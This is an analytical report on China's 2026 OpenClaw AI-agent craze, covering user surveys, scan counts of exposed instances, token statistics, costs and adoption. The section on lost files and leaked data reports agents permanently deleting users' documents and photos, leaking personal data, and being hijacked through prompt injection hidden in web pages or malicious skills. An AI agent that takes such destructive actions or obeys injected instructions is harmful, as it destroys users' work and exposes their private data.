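Most of this gap probably comes from how each source defines a user. QuestMobile counted people who opened an app in a single month, while CNNIC counted anyone who had used a product in the previous six months. Someone who tried DeepSeek in February 2025 and never used it again would be in CNNIC's total for June but not in QuestMobile's. CNNIC also includes people who used AI only on a website or inside another app.

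The gap narrowed over the following year, as QuestMobile's number rose from 52 percent of CNNIC's in June 2025 to about 71 percent in June 2026. Occasional users seem to have been turning into monthly ones, which CNNIC's survey alone could not have shown. The comparison is rough, because some people may also have switched to apps from other kinds of product. For example, the number using AI through websites on a computer fell by 22.8 percent over the same year.

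In CNNIC's December survey, 41.4 percent of generative AI users, or about 250 million people, said they had used an assistant built into their device. QuestMobile's figure for phone makers' AI apps was 755 million monthly users in June 2026, which exceeds CNNIC's total for all generative AI. The difference may arise because many phone owners open the assistant by accident, or use it to set an alarm without thinking of it as generative AI. Average use of 5.7 minutes a month is consistent with this.

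For desktop software, CNNIC's figure is the higher one. In its survey, 24.7 percent of generative AI users, about 149 million people, used a "client application", which normally means a program installed on a computer. 杨 gives 18 million monthly users for such programs in June 2026. A six-month window is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Some respondents may have taken the term to mean a phone app, so CNNIC's breakdown by product is probably less reliable than its total.

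The app-tracking data therefore support CNNIC's finding that hundreds of millions of people in China use generative AI and that the number has been rising fast. QuestMobile's 499 million is a better guide to regular use than CNNIC's 700 million, although it leaves out people who use AI only through other products.

### No figure for agents

CNNIC's December survey sorted generative AI products into five types (phone apps, assistants built into devices, websites, client applications and plug-ins) and had no category for agents. Someone already running OpenClaw that month would have counted among the 602 million, but the results would not distinguish that person from someone who had asked Doubao for a recipe. The purposes that users gave don't identify agent users either. One of them, "life assistant", sounds close to what people wanted from OpenClaw, but 30.0 percent of users had already given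 it in June 2025, five months before Steinberger wrote OpenClaw's first code.

Adding a question about agents might not solve the problem. The Chinese word for agent, 智能体, covers a wide range of products. CNNIC uses it for a Shanghai tourism service that plans itineraries, writes travel notes and has served visitors about 13 million times. Many people who had used such a service could truthfully say they had used a 智能体 without having given software access to their files or email.

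杨 attributes the decline of AI plug-ins and websites partly to the rapid spread of agents, but does not say how many people use them. Other possible causes include better models, which the same article mentions, and the popularity of the AI companies' own apps.

The survey offers some indirect evidence about who could have installed OpenClaw in its original form, which needed a computer or a rented server. In December 2025, 99.6 percent of internet users went online by phone, but only 32.5 percent used a desktop computer and 31.2 percent a laptop. Some people used both, so the desktop and laptop shares can't be added.

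Only 36.2 percent of internet users said they were proficient at finding, downloading, installing and setting up software, even though the question included phone apps. Only 20.8 percent said they were proficient at changing security and privacy settings. People may misjudge their own skills, and those who lack them can get help from a friend or a paid installer. Still, the answers fit what reporters saw in March, when many people who wanted an agent needed someone else to set it up.

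## Counts of running agents and of tokens processed

CNNIC's survey had no category for agents, but internet scans can count copies of one agent. In mid-March 2026 SecurityScorecard, an American security company, found 85,000 active instances (running copies) of OpenClaw in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026), an article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. These figures don't measure how many people use OpenClaw, because one person can run several instances and several people can share one.

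### How a scan finds OpenClaw and what it misses

Every machine connected directly to the internet has a numerical address and thousands of numbered ports through which programs can accept connections. OpenClaw uses port 18789 by default. A scanner sends requests to a very large number of addresses and checks the replies for signs of OpenClaw's control panel, the web page where the owner manages the agent.

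In February SecurityScorecard first searched for the title of that page and found 24,034 instances, according to Techzine. It then searched for the favicon, the small icon a browser shows on a tab, and had confirmed 40,214 instances by the end of the investigation. Some of the increase came from new installations and some probably from the better search method. Only 23,505 of the instances showed an active control panel.

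A scanner rarely gets a reply from a home computer. The devices in a household usually share one public address, which belongs to the router, and the router doesn't pass unexpected requests from outside to the laptop running OpenClaw. The agent still works because it opens its own connections to the chat app and the AI model, and the router lets the replies back in. Office firewalls hide agents in much the same way.

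A rented server normally has a public address, so the settings matter much more there. SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), by Censys, another company that scans the internet, describes the software as designed to run locally or behind a protected connection. If an owner closes the port, the agent keeps running but no longer appears in the count, as longform.social (2026) points out.

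The scans therefore mostly count agents on rented servers that their owners have left open to the internet. SecurityScorecard looked for these machines because it wanted to measure risk rather than popularity. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flags 35.4 percent of the observed deployments as open to attackers who could run their own commands on them.

China's count could be too low or too high compared with the American one. According to CFR, computer sales on Tmall, one of Alibaba's shopping sites, rose 40 percent in March as people bought machines just to run agents. A scan would miss most of those machines. But Tencent and its competitors were steering beginners towards rented servers, which are easier to find. If Americans more often ran OpenClaw at home, the scan would exaggerate China's lead.

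Scans also record the location of the server, which may differ from the user's. In February, 45 percent of the instances ran on Alibaba Cloud but only 37 percent were in China, so at least 8 percent ran on Alibaba servers outside China. Some of the people using those servers may well have been in China.

### From China's lead to America's

Censys found the most visible instances in the United States at the end of January, followed by China and Singapore. China ranked first in SecurityScorecard's February scan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. China's 37 percent share works out to about 14,900 instances, so the 85,000 found in mid-March were nearly six times as many.

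The sixfold increase may partly reflect a change in counting method, although the queues in Shenzhen and Beijing make rapid growth in those weeks plausible. SecurityScorecard's worldwide total had already risen from 40,214 to 135,000 during February. In mid-March its counts for China and the United States alone totaled 133,900, almost the same as the earlier worldwide total. The company may have used a stricter test in March for what counted as active.

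Two other counts were online by June. GeoDataViewer's *OpenClaw Exposure Map* showed 40,886 instances in China and 16,860 in the United States. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, fanweixiao's summary of a public watchboard, gives much larger numbers. It deserves less weight because it does not explain its method and also promotes a commercial service for running agents.

| Date in 2026 | Count | Worldwide | China | United States |
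|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | over 21,000 | second place | first place |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | 40,214 | about 14,900 (calculated) | – |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard, in longform.social | 135,000 | – | – |
| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard, in CFR | – | 85,000 | 48,900 |
| 31 March | Censys, in longform.social | 63,070 | – | – |
| By June | GeoDataViewer | – | 40,886 | 16,860 |
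| By June | Watchboard, in fanweixiao | 605,904 | 345,097 | 151,562 |

The watchboard's number for China is more than eight times GeoDataViewer's, so none of these totals reliably measures how many agents were running. The ratio between China and the United States is more consistent across the three sources. China had 1.7 times as many instances as the United States in SecurityScorecard's March count, 2.4 times as many on GeoDataViewer's map and 2.3 times as many on the watchboard.

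By 1 September the United States had more instances than China, according to Capelouto, who gave no numbers. No later figures are known for either country. If GeoDataViewer's map was roughly right, in about three months either the American number more than doubled, the Chinese number fell by more than half, or smaller changes in both put the United States ahead.

Capelouto links the change to Chinese users losing interest, which is probably a large part of the explanation. But some owners may have closed their ports after the security warnings, and others may have moved to Chinese products that a scan for OpenClaw would not detect. A fall in the count of open instances is therefore weaker evidence of lost interest than a fall in use would be.

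### How small the count is

SecurityScorecard's count of 85,000 instances is about one for every 7,100 of CNNIC's 602 million generative AI users. The watchboard's higher count is one for every 1,700. If Fu Sheng's offhand guess of 1 percent of the public is right, the March scan missed more than 99 percent of the people who had OpenClaw.

The count certainly missed many instances, since Tencent Cloud alone had more than 100,000 OpenClaw users in early March, more than the number of instances found in the whole country a week or so later. A company's count of its users, by contrast, can overstate use because it can include people who set up a server during the craze and never went back to it.

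GeoDataViewer's map listed 11,473 instances on Tencent's servers, or about one for every nine users Tencent had reported. If SecurityScorecard's scan detected the same proportion of instances throughout China, the real number in March would have been around 740,000, or one for every 800 generative AI users. This estimate is crude. Some of Tencent's customers had probably quit by June, which would make the true number lower, and instances on home computers would make it higher.

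GitHub stars are another common measure. OpenClaw had more than 247,000 by 9 March, according to China Innovation Watch. A star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add, whether or not they install the program. The total is worldwide, and because people rarely remove their stars, it would keep rising even after they had stopped using the software.

### The national token figures

The Chinese government publishes counts of the tokens, or units of text and other data, that AI models process. The National Data Administration reported an average of 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *China's daily AI token usage surges past 140 trillion* (2026). It put the 2025 total at about 21.1 quadrillion, according to People's Daily Online's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). By June 2026 the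 daily figure had passed 500 trillion, according to WAM's *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (2026).

| Date | Tokens a day | Tokens a day per resident (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | 70 |
| Average for 2025 (calculated) | 58 trillion | 41,000 |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | 71,000 |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | 100,000 |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | 356,000 |

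The June figure is the newest. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave it as the latest on 17 November. Some November publications used an older figure. For example, Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) covers a newly released official report about the internet that used the March figure.

In English, 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel. People in China can't be exchanging an average of that much text per resident with chatbots every day. In December, users of AI companies' own apps spent an average of less than five minutes a day in them.

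By a rough calculation, ordinary chatting could account for only a small share of the total. Generating one minute of video takes more than a million tokens, over 100 times as many as an ordinary text conversation, according to HK01's *120萬億Token！中國AI正在「卷」死美國* (2026). That implies around 10,000 tokens per conversation. If all 602 million generative AI users had one conversation every day, they would use 6 trillion tokens, or 4 percent of the March figure. Chatbots that search the web or read long documents use more, but even five times as many tokens would be only about a fifth of the total.

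### Why agents use so many tokens

TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) and 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* both attribute China's daily token use partly to agents' repeated calls to the model.

Because the record of the task gets longer with each call, the total number of tokens grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the instructions and list of tools come to F tokens and each call adds d tokens to the record. Over n calls, the model then processes nF + dn(n − 1)/2 input tokens. If F is 10,000 and d is 2,000, a task with 12 calls uses 252,000 input tokens, and one with 24 calls uses 792,000, more than three times as many.

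Reported figures for OpenClaw are of the same order. One active session can exceed 200,000 tokens, and a heavy user can use 50 million in a day, according to China Innovation Watch. CFR says an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chat, but it also says chats take only thousands of tokens while agent tasks take hundreds of thousands or millions. The multiplier looks too low for the longer tasks, since 30 times a 5,000-token chat is only 150,000 tokens.

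Even so, OpenClaw was probably a small part of the national total. If all 85,000 instances in SecurityScorecard's scan had belonged to heavy users, they would have processed 4.25 trillion tokens a day, about 3 percent of the March figure. The cruder estimate of 740,000 instances, each running one session of 200,000 tokens a day, gives a share of about 0.1 percent. Other agents, especially those that write code or work inside companies, may account for far more.

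The Wire China treats the rise from 100 trillion to 140 trillion tokens a day as reflecting growing agent use, but video could also explain some of it. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, attributed the growth in use of the company's Doubao models to both video creation and agents, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). At a million tokens a minute, 10 million minutes of AI video a day would explain a quarter of the national increase. HK01 also reported that individual users' token consumption had risen 16-fold in about a month, which fits the timing of the OpenClaw craze, but it did not give the starting amount.

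### Problems with the national totals

The Doubao figures are hard to reconcile with the government's. ByteDance's models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March, twice as many as three months earlier. Subtracting ByteDance's tokens from the national totals leaves 40 trillion a day for all other companies combined at the end of 2025 and 20 trillion in March. The rest of the industry would have been processing half as many tokens at the height of the craze, when Tencent, Alibaba and others were promoting agents.

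By June, Doubao had reached 180 trillion tokens a day, according to 凤凰网's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Subtracting that from the national total of 500 trillion would leave 320 trillion for everyone else, up from 20 trillion three months earlier. Growth that fast is very unlikely. More likely, ByteDance and the government count different things, or the government's count covered more companies in June than in March.

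Other official and semi-official figures conflict too. IT之家 (2026) reported that CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, put the national figure for June at just over 175 trillion tokens a day, which is less than ByteDance's figure for its own models. A spokesman for the 国家统计局 (2026), the national statistics bureau, said in July that daily use had reached several hundred trillion, which fits 500 trillion better.

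The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another government research institute, also put June's use at about 500 trillion tokens a day but called that nearly four times the level of December 2025, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). The data administration's figures give a fivefold rise. China Telecom's research institute forecast a total of 100 quadrillion tokens for 2026, or an average of 274 trillion a day, according to The Standard's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026). At the June rate, the second half of the year alone would come close to that total.

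China was still developing common rules for counting tokens in November. On the 20th, Liu Liehong, the head of the data administration, listed standards for metering and billing tokens among its next tasks, according to 每经网 (2026). Until those standards exist, it is safest to conclude only that token use grew very quickly, because the exact rate is uncertain.

Most of this processing is probably also not billed by the token. Customers of China's public cloud services used 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, according to 凤凰网, which is 9 percent of the data administration's total for the year. Companies' own products, such as the Doubao chatbot, are likely to make up much of the remainder. An AI summary above search results uses tokens even if nobody reads it. TechNode (2026) points out that the 500 trillion figure measures processing, not numbers of users.

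### What OpenRouter measures

The AP used a different source, reporting that Chinese models had recently overtaken American ones in weekly token use on OpenRouter (as printed in the Taipei Times, 2026). The sentence began with the surge in agents among Chinese businesses, so a reader could easily take the comparison as evidence about use in China.

OpenRouter passes requests from customers' programs to companies that run the requested models, and records the number of tokens. Its rankings group those tokens by the model's maker, not by the user's location, so a programmer in Ohio who uses DeepSeek adds to the Chinese total.

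HK01 reported in early April that only 6.01 percent of OpenRouter's users were developers in China, compared with 47.17 percent in the United States. Chinese models accounted for 61 percent of weekly tokens at the time. Developers in China can buy access directly from Chinese companies, so they have little need for an intermediary.

Yang's article *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* cites OpenRouter data showing that Chinese models overtook American ones in the first two weeks of March. The title may mislead, because these data do not compare use in the two countries. No official figures do either, because other countries had not published data like China's, according to The Wire China.

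OpenRouter is also small by comparison. etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026) reports that it handled 252 trillion tokens worldwide in the week of 23–29 November, or 36 trillion a day. That is about 7 percent of what the data administration reported for China alone in June. If Chinese customers still made up 6 percent of OpenRouter's users and used an average amount, it would process about 2 trillion tokens a day for them.

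### Chinese models abroad

The AP also suggested that China's use of AI may shape how people in other countries use it. OpenRouter's data are much more relevant to this claim because most of its customers are outside China. The data show a striking change.

A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, rose from 1.2 percent of use in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025 (ARY News, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*). In early February 2026, Chinese models passed American ones for the first time among the nine most used, according to HSBC figures in Gordon. By July, they accounted for about 60 percent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, up from less than 10 percent a year before (eWeek, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token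 Usage on OpenRouter*, 2026).

In the last full week of November, the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine processed 165.94 trillion tokens and the American ones 13.94 trillion. This was the Chinese models' 31st consecutive week in the lead, so the run began in the week of 27 April, just before the AP's report. Their earlier lead, in February and March, must have lapsed before then.

etnet calculated that use of Chinese models was 11.9 times that of American ones, but this ratio leaves out every model below ninth place. Those smaller models processed about 72 trillion tokens between them. If all of them were American, the Chinese lead would shrink to slightly less than two to one. Chinese models still had at least 66 percent of the total, although a single one, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, supplied about 40 percent on its own.

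Rankings of the top models can mislead in the same way when a few popular models lead. In late February, Chinese models accounted for 61 percent of the tokens processed by the top ten models. But Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, describes Chinese open models as only a small fraction of all use on OpenRouter around March, rising to more than 50 percent by the summer.

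Low prices are a large part of Chinese models' appeal. Chinese models can cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones, according to CFR. At those prices, a 60 percent Chinese share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter would make up only about 7 to 23 percent of their spending there, if the other 40 percent went to American models. Asplund found that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60 percent as cheaper models spread. OpenClaw also helped some Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became its default free model, according to China Innovation Watch, so some users ended up with it without comparing it with others.

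OpenRouter is not a fair sample of the American market either. It attracts customers who want to switch between models and compare prices, while a company that relies on one American model can buy access directly from its maker. People who use ChatGPT in its own app don't appear in the data.

Many developers abroad nevertheless build with Chinese models, though it is much less clear that this has anything to do with how people in China use AI. HK01 argues, plausibly, that heavy use at home lowers the cost of each token and so helps Chinese companies compete abroad. But the models were popular abroad before the OpenClaw craze. They had reached nearly 30 percent on OpenRouter in 2025, and MiniMax, one of the companies behind them, earned more than 70 percent of its revenue outside China that year, according to Gordon. OpenClaw itself came to China from abroad. An Austrian wrote it, and in January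 more of its visible copies were running in the United States than in China.

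## Users' accounts of costs, faults and giving up

What users told reporters, nearly all of it in the spring of 2026, is the best evidence of whether agents did what their owners wanted, which counts of running agents can't show. Some users found an agent useful for everyday work, while others lost files or ran up large bills.

### Uses that worked

Zhao Yikang, the student in Macao, gave one of the most favourable accounts. He told the AP that he used OpenClaw in his studies and daily life, as well as to make videos and run social media accounts during his internship. His use of it for several kinds of work is more convincing than one successful demonstration would be. His tasks also suited an agent, because he could judge the results at a glance and throw away a bad video without losing anything else.

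Mark Yang, a Shanghai designer who took up OpenClaw early, said that at first it felt like having a "virtual employee" to handle his work, according to MGR Online, a Thai news site drawing on the South China Morning Post. Fan Xinquan, the retired electronics worker, told Reuters that it "can actually help you accomplish many practical things", but he had only recently started using it and was speaking at a company's training event. The technology blogger Yan Cong had something closer to a settled routine, using OpenClaw to write scripts and prepare reports.

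Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gave the most elaborate example. He said a colleague had built four agents to run an artificial influencer on social media. One looked for trends in the news, another developed an argument, and two wrote and edited. The Wire China, which reported his remarks, did not say whether the agents used OpenClaw. Alibaba sells AI models and agents, so Tsai had a commercial interest in telling the story.

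All these accounts date from March to May. They are good evidence that some people found real uses for agents, but not that those people were still using them in the autumn.

### Lost files and leaked data

A Shanghai consultant surnamed Luo told QClaw, Tencent's one-click version of OpenClaw, to organise his files into two folders. It permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports he had written for clients. "I will not let AI touch my work computer again," he told The Wire China.

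The exact cause is not known, but sorting files involves commands that can easily destroy them. For example, if an agent moves files one by one to a folder that doesn't exist, the computer may give the first file the folder's name, then overwrite it with each later file until only the last is left. Files lost this way don't go to the recycle bin, and files deleted by command usually don't either. An agent can process many files before its owner notices anything wrong.

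Vested Finance's *Why millions of Chinese are obsessing over a lobster* describes a similar case involving Guo, a software professional in Hangzhou. He followed an online tutorial and ran into a problem, and when he tried to fix it, the agent deleted almost everything on his hard drive, including years of photographs. An investment firm's blog is a weaker source than an interview with the person affected, but if the story is accurate, technical experience did not protect Guo or Summer Yue, the AI safety researcher who lost her inbox.

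Other users told The Wire China's reporter or wrote online that their agents had given personal information, company finances and IP addresses to strangers. An attacker can cause such leaks by hiding instructions in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. The AI model receives both the page and the user's request as text, so it may follow the hidden instructions as if the user had written them.

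Attackers can also hide malicious code in skills, the agent's plug-ins. The security company Snyk found critical problems, such as malware, in 13 percent of the skills on two popular sites, according to The Wire China. The percentage is of skills offered, not skills installed, so it doesn't measure how many users were affected.

Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, pointed out that an agent can turn a model's error into an action even without an attacker. This is more likely in longer tasks. If a model has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one mistake in n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 11 percent for 12 steps and 38 percent for 48. The agent can recover from most mistakes by trying again, but a mistaken deletion is harder to undo.

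Luo's experience is good evidence of how an agent can fail, but not of how often agents do. Reporters and social media users are more likely to pass on a story about an agent losing files than one about an agent organising them correctly. Companies and paid installers, however, had reasons to publicise successes, and many people whose agents did nothing useful probably just stopped using them.

If 100 of Tencent Cloud's 100,000 or more OpenClaw users had reported losing files, the true rate could be 0.1%, or many times higher if most people who lost files didn't report it. Estimating the rate would require a random sample of users or the companies' own error records, and no known study has used either.

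### What an agent cost each month

The technology blogger Yuan Guoxing listed the costs of "raising a lobster" in a post that Global Voices translated. A Mac Mini desktop cost at least 4,300 yuan, and renting an entry-level server cost 50 to 200 yuan a month. A cheap Chinese model added 30 to 80 yuan a month, which Yuan said was barely enough to keep the agent running. Serious work cost from tens of yuan to more than a hundred a day, and a top model such as GPT cost several hundred.

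The table converts these prices to monthly budgets, spreading the Mac Mini's price over three years and leaving out electricity. The daily amounts for heavier use are examples from within Yuan's ranges.

| Set-up | Machine or server (yuan a month) | Model (yuan a month) | Total (yuan a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server, cheap model | 50–200 | 30–80 | 80–280 |
| Mac Mini, cheap model | about 120 | 30–80 | 150–200 |
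| Rented server, 50–100 yuan of work a day | 50–200 | 1,500–3,000 | 1,550–3,200 |
| Rented server, top model at 300–500 yuan a day | 50–200 | 9,000–15,000 | 9,050–15,200 |

An ordinary user could therefore run an agent for 80 to 280 yuan a month, or less with one of the 99-yuan-a-year servers that CNA found. Buying a Mac Mini was a much bigger financial risk. It cost as much as renting a server for 21 months at 200 yuan a month, or for more than seven years at 50 yuan, so it made sense mainly for people who wanted the computer anyway. Someone who gave up after a month would have spent about 4,350 yuan, minus whatever they got for reselling the computer.

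Yuan also said an ordinary computer would become very slow. That was probably an exaggeration, since the AI model usually runs on other computers. Luo's experience suggests a better reason for using a separate machine, which is to prevent the agent from deleting files on the user's main computer.

### How the bill grows

An agent can cost money even when it has nothing to do. One that checks for new work every 30 minutes and sends the model 10,000 tokens each time would use 480,000 tokens a day, or 14.4 million a month. At an illustrative price of 2 yuan per million tokens, the checks alone would cost about 29 yuan a month, almost all of Yuan's lowest monthly budget for a model.

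Actual work soon costs more than the checks. At the same price per token, a heavy user who uses 50 million tokens a day would pay 100 yuan a day, or 3,000 yuan a month. With a model that costs five times as much per token, that would be 15,000 yuan a month. Discounts for repeated text would lower these amounts, but the totals are close to Yuan's. At 69 yuan a night, Yang Dali's automated emails would cost about 2,070 yuan over 30 nights.

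One user found that a complex debugging job could cost far more, tens of thousands of yuan in a day, according to HK01's *OpenClaw爆紅迅速幻滅？*. At 2 yuan per million tokens, 20,000 yuan would buy 10 billion tokens, or 200 times the heavy user's daily amount. Unless the figure is exaggerated, the user must have chosen a much more expensive model or let the agent run out of control. Either way, the figure is a poor guide to what most people paid.

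Prices have both risen and fallen since the spring. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in a second column, printed in the Taipei Times, that the craze gave Chinese model companies a reason to charge more for tokens after months of price wars. Global Times later reported that token prices in China had doubled. If token prices for the cheap models on Yuan's list doubled and server prices stayed the same, the ordinary monthly budget would rise from 80–280 yuan to 110–360 yuan.

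Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reports in *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) that large Chinese companies have brought out cheaper office agents. Costs doubled for people who had been running OpenClaw on a subscription to Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, after Anthropic stopped allowing this and they had to pay by the token. This probably affected few people in mainland China, where Anthropic does not officially offer Claude.

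### From installing to removing

On 11 March, five days after Tencent's event in Shenzhen, a Chinese reporter found sellers on Xianyu offering to remove OpenClaw remotely or at the customer's home, according to HK01. The next day many people were searching Xianyu for help uninstalling it. One seller in Shanghai charged 299 yuan and had completed more than 10 orders, according to MGR Online. Others made money by recovering files that agents had deleted, Thorbecke wrote.

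The trade in paid removals seems to have been much smaller than the trade in installation, in which a single business had taken 7,000 orders. But the number of paid removals is a poor measure of how many people gave up, because anyone who lost interest could stop using the agent or cancel the server.

The official warnings of 10 March gave people another reason to remove OpenClaw. The Ministry of State Security later warned that attackers could hijack agents to commit fraud or spread disinformation, and regulators banned employees of government agencies and state-owned companies from deploying OpenClaw, according to The Wire China. Many users switched to Chinese versions that they considered safer, according to Global Voices, but one of those versions, QClaw, erased Luo's files.

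### The decline over the summer

The AP said in May that broad interest had not faded. It may have meant only that people remained interested despite the official warnings, which is easy to believe because Tencent's tour of free installation sessions continued into April. The statement is more doubtful as a description of early May, since Thorbecke had already written, weeks into the craze, that some of the initial excitement had waned.

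Google searches for OpenClaw peaked in March, plunged in April and were close to zero by July, according to ifeng's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026). These figures mostly reflect interest outside mainland China, where Google's search engine is blocked. Huxiu reported that visits to OpenClaw's GitHub page, which come from all over the world, halved during April. Interest had peaked so high that even half of it was substantial, so the AP could have been right that many people were curious in May, even though the craze was already subsiding.

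Steinberger himself had stopped using OpenClaw by the end of August, according to Huxiu. He said he was dealing with daily security incidents and large batches of AI-generated code changes from other people.

ifeng blamed the decline on OpenClaw's complicated set-up and on competition. Chinese AI companies had brought out agents that worked with their own models, so users no longer had to connect the parts themselves. Some people who stopped using OpenClaw may therefore have moved to another agent.

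A Chinese technology outlet called the lobster a "relic of the past", mainly because OpenClaw was hard to set up and tokens were expensive. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, featured the article in issue 373 of *ChinAI*, his newsletter of translations from Chinese. Capelouto quoted it in Semafor on 1 September, along with analysts who thought people outside China may have overstated the Chinese public's excitement about AI. He added that optimism about AI in general was still higher in China.

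Ding was not neutral on the subject. In the previous issue, *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) restated his view that China has a "substantial diffusion deficit in AI", meaning that it lags in putting the technology to wide use. An article about a craze that did not last fitted this view. But Ding did not write the article, and its two explanations match what users had been saying since March.

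### OpenClaw 2.0

On 31 August OpenClaw's developers released version 2026.8.1, which they called OpenClaw 2.0. They had planned to simplify installation and rebuild the browser version, but ended up changing almost every main part of the program, according to ifanr's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026). More than 900 people contributed, and nearly seven weeks passed without a stable release. Before that, stable releases had come out about every two days, so users sometimes finished one update and found another waiting.

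The new installer looks for AI subscriptions, access keys and models already on the computer, sets up what it can and leaves out settings that a beginner doesn't need yet. The browser version now opens into a conversation with the agent and shows the progress of running tasks. Earlier versions broke down when a conversation's record grew too long, so people often had to repeat background information every few days. Version 2.0 added a memory feature to deal with this, according to Huxiu.

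These changes address many of the complaints from the spring, but some are less useful in China. The installer can reuse a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, for instance, but neither service is officially available in mainland China. Easier installation also doesn't make tokens cheaper. A day after the release, Huxiu wrote that it had come too late to revive the craze, but people had not yet had much time to try the new version.

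### What the craze amounted to

Thorbecke attributed much of the hype to "pure fear of missing out". She took the long queues as a sign that ordinary people needed help using the tool. Global Voices reported that state-funded media tried to cool the craze because the marketing had made people fear being shut out of the job market unless they mastered agents.

Companies had reasons to encourage that anxiety. Fortune (2026) reported that major Chinese cloud providers released their own versions of OpenClaw in about a month, and Tencent's shares surged after it launched a compatible agent called WorkBuddy, according to Thorbecke's first column. But marketing doesn't explain all of the interest, since Zhao and Yan Cong had found uses for their agents, and many visitors to the installation events were simply curious.

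Thorbecke also made the best-known case that the craze mattered even if it was a fad. She expected it to fade among consumers but leave Chinese AI companies with more demand for tokens, more experience with real tasks and more data for training their models. This is consistent with her view of the queues, because a craze that people join out of anxiety can still change the industry.

The official token count kept rising through June, but interest in OpenClaw was falling by then, so it is hard to attribute much of the increase to OpenClaw, especially since its share was probably small even in March. The craze may have contributed indirectly if it led companies to build other agents.

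There is better evidence that the craze led to products that were easier to use. On 20 May, Alibaba released MuleRun, a service that uses agents to run code and automate tasks, which the Council on Foreign Relations described as a polished response to the craze. Huxiu named several other products that dealt with specific complaints about OpenClaw, for example by running in the cloud or needing almost no set-up. Chinese agent companies completed 83 funding deals in the first half of 2026, 131 percent more than a year earlier, although investors' enthusiasm then cooled sharply. Some of these products would surely have appeared anyway, because companies in China and elsewhere were already working on agents.

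QClaw spared Luo the difficult installation, but it also let him give an agent access to his work files without learning much about how it worked, so easier products are not always safer. Tencent's decision to close QClaw in December shows that easy installation is not enough to keep people using an agent.

It is much harder to tell whether the craze taught people what agents are. Millions must have seen the videos of the queues, and those who tried an agent learned that it could act on a computer and make serious mistakes. After learning this, Luo decided not to install such software again. If many others reacted as he did, the craze may have introduced people to agents but also put them off using them. To find out, researchers would need to ask former OpenClaw users whether they now use another agent, and no known survey has done this.

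## Evidence from firms and workplaces

While many individuals were giving up on OpenClaw, more Chinese firms were reporting that they used agents. Shaqiu, a Chinese think tank, put the share at 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 and 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures come from a November Xinhua story, which The Express Tribune published in Pakistan as *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). The story does not include the number of firms surveyed or the questions Shaqiu asked, so a firm where one employee had tried an agent may have counted the same as one that used agents to run its warehouse.

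### How many firms use agents

The market research company IDC found much faster growth among industrial firms, where the share deploying large models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. CNNIC later cited this finding. China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution* reported both figures in August 2025, so the 2025 figure cannot cover the whole year.

Shaqiu's 40.3 percent is lower than IDC's earlier 47.5 percent, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that use fell. IDC counted large models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as well as agents. Its figure could include a factory that used a chatbot to search its repair manuals but had no agent. IDC also looked only at industrial firms, while Shaqiu's figure is for enterprises in general.

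Shi Qinghua, a vice president of Baidu's cloud business, has called manufacturing the industry where agents are most valuable and least widespread (何, 2026, *Agent进企业，百度智能云继续向深处走*). Baidu sells agents to manufacturers, so Shi had a reason to describe an untapped market. Still, his remark is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure that nearly half of industrial firms use agents in production. Many of those firms were probably using AI in the office or running a trial.

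The accounting and consulting firm KPMG has published one of the few comparisons of agent use in China and other countries. In its survey for the third quarter of 2026, 81 percent of Chinese firms had deployed agents in their technology or IT departments, compared with 69 percent worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). KPMG surveyed 2,131 senior executives in 20 countries. According to a Greek news report, newmoney's *KPMG*, their organisations planned to spend an average of $210 million each on AI over the next 12 months, which means that many of them must be very large.

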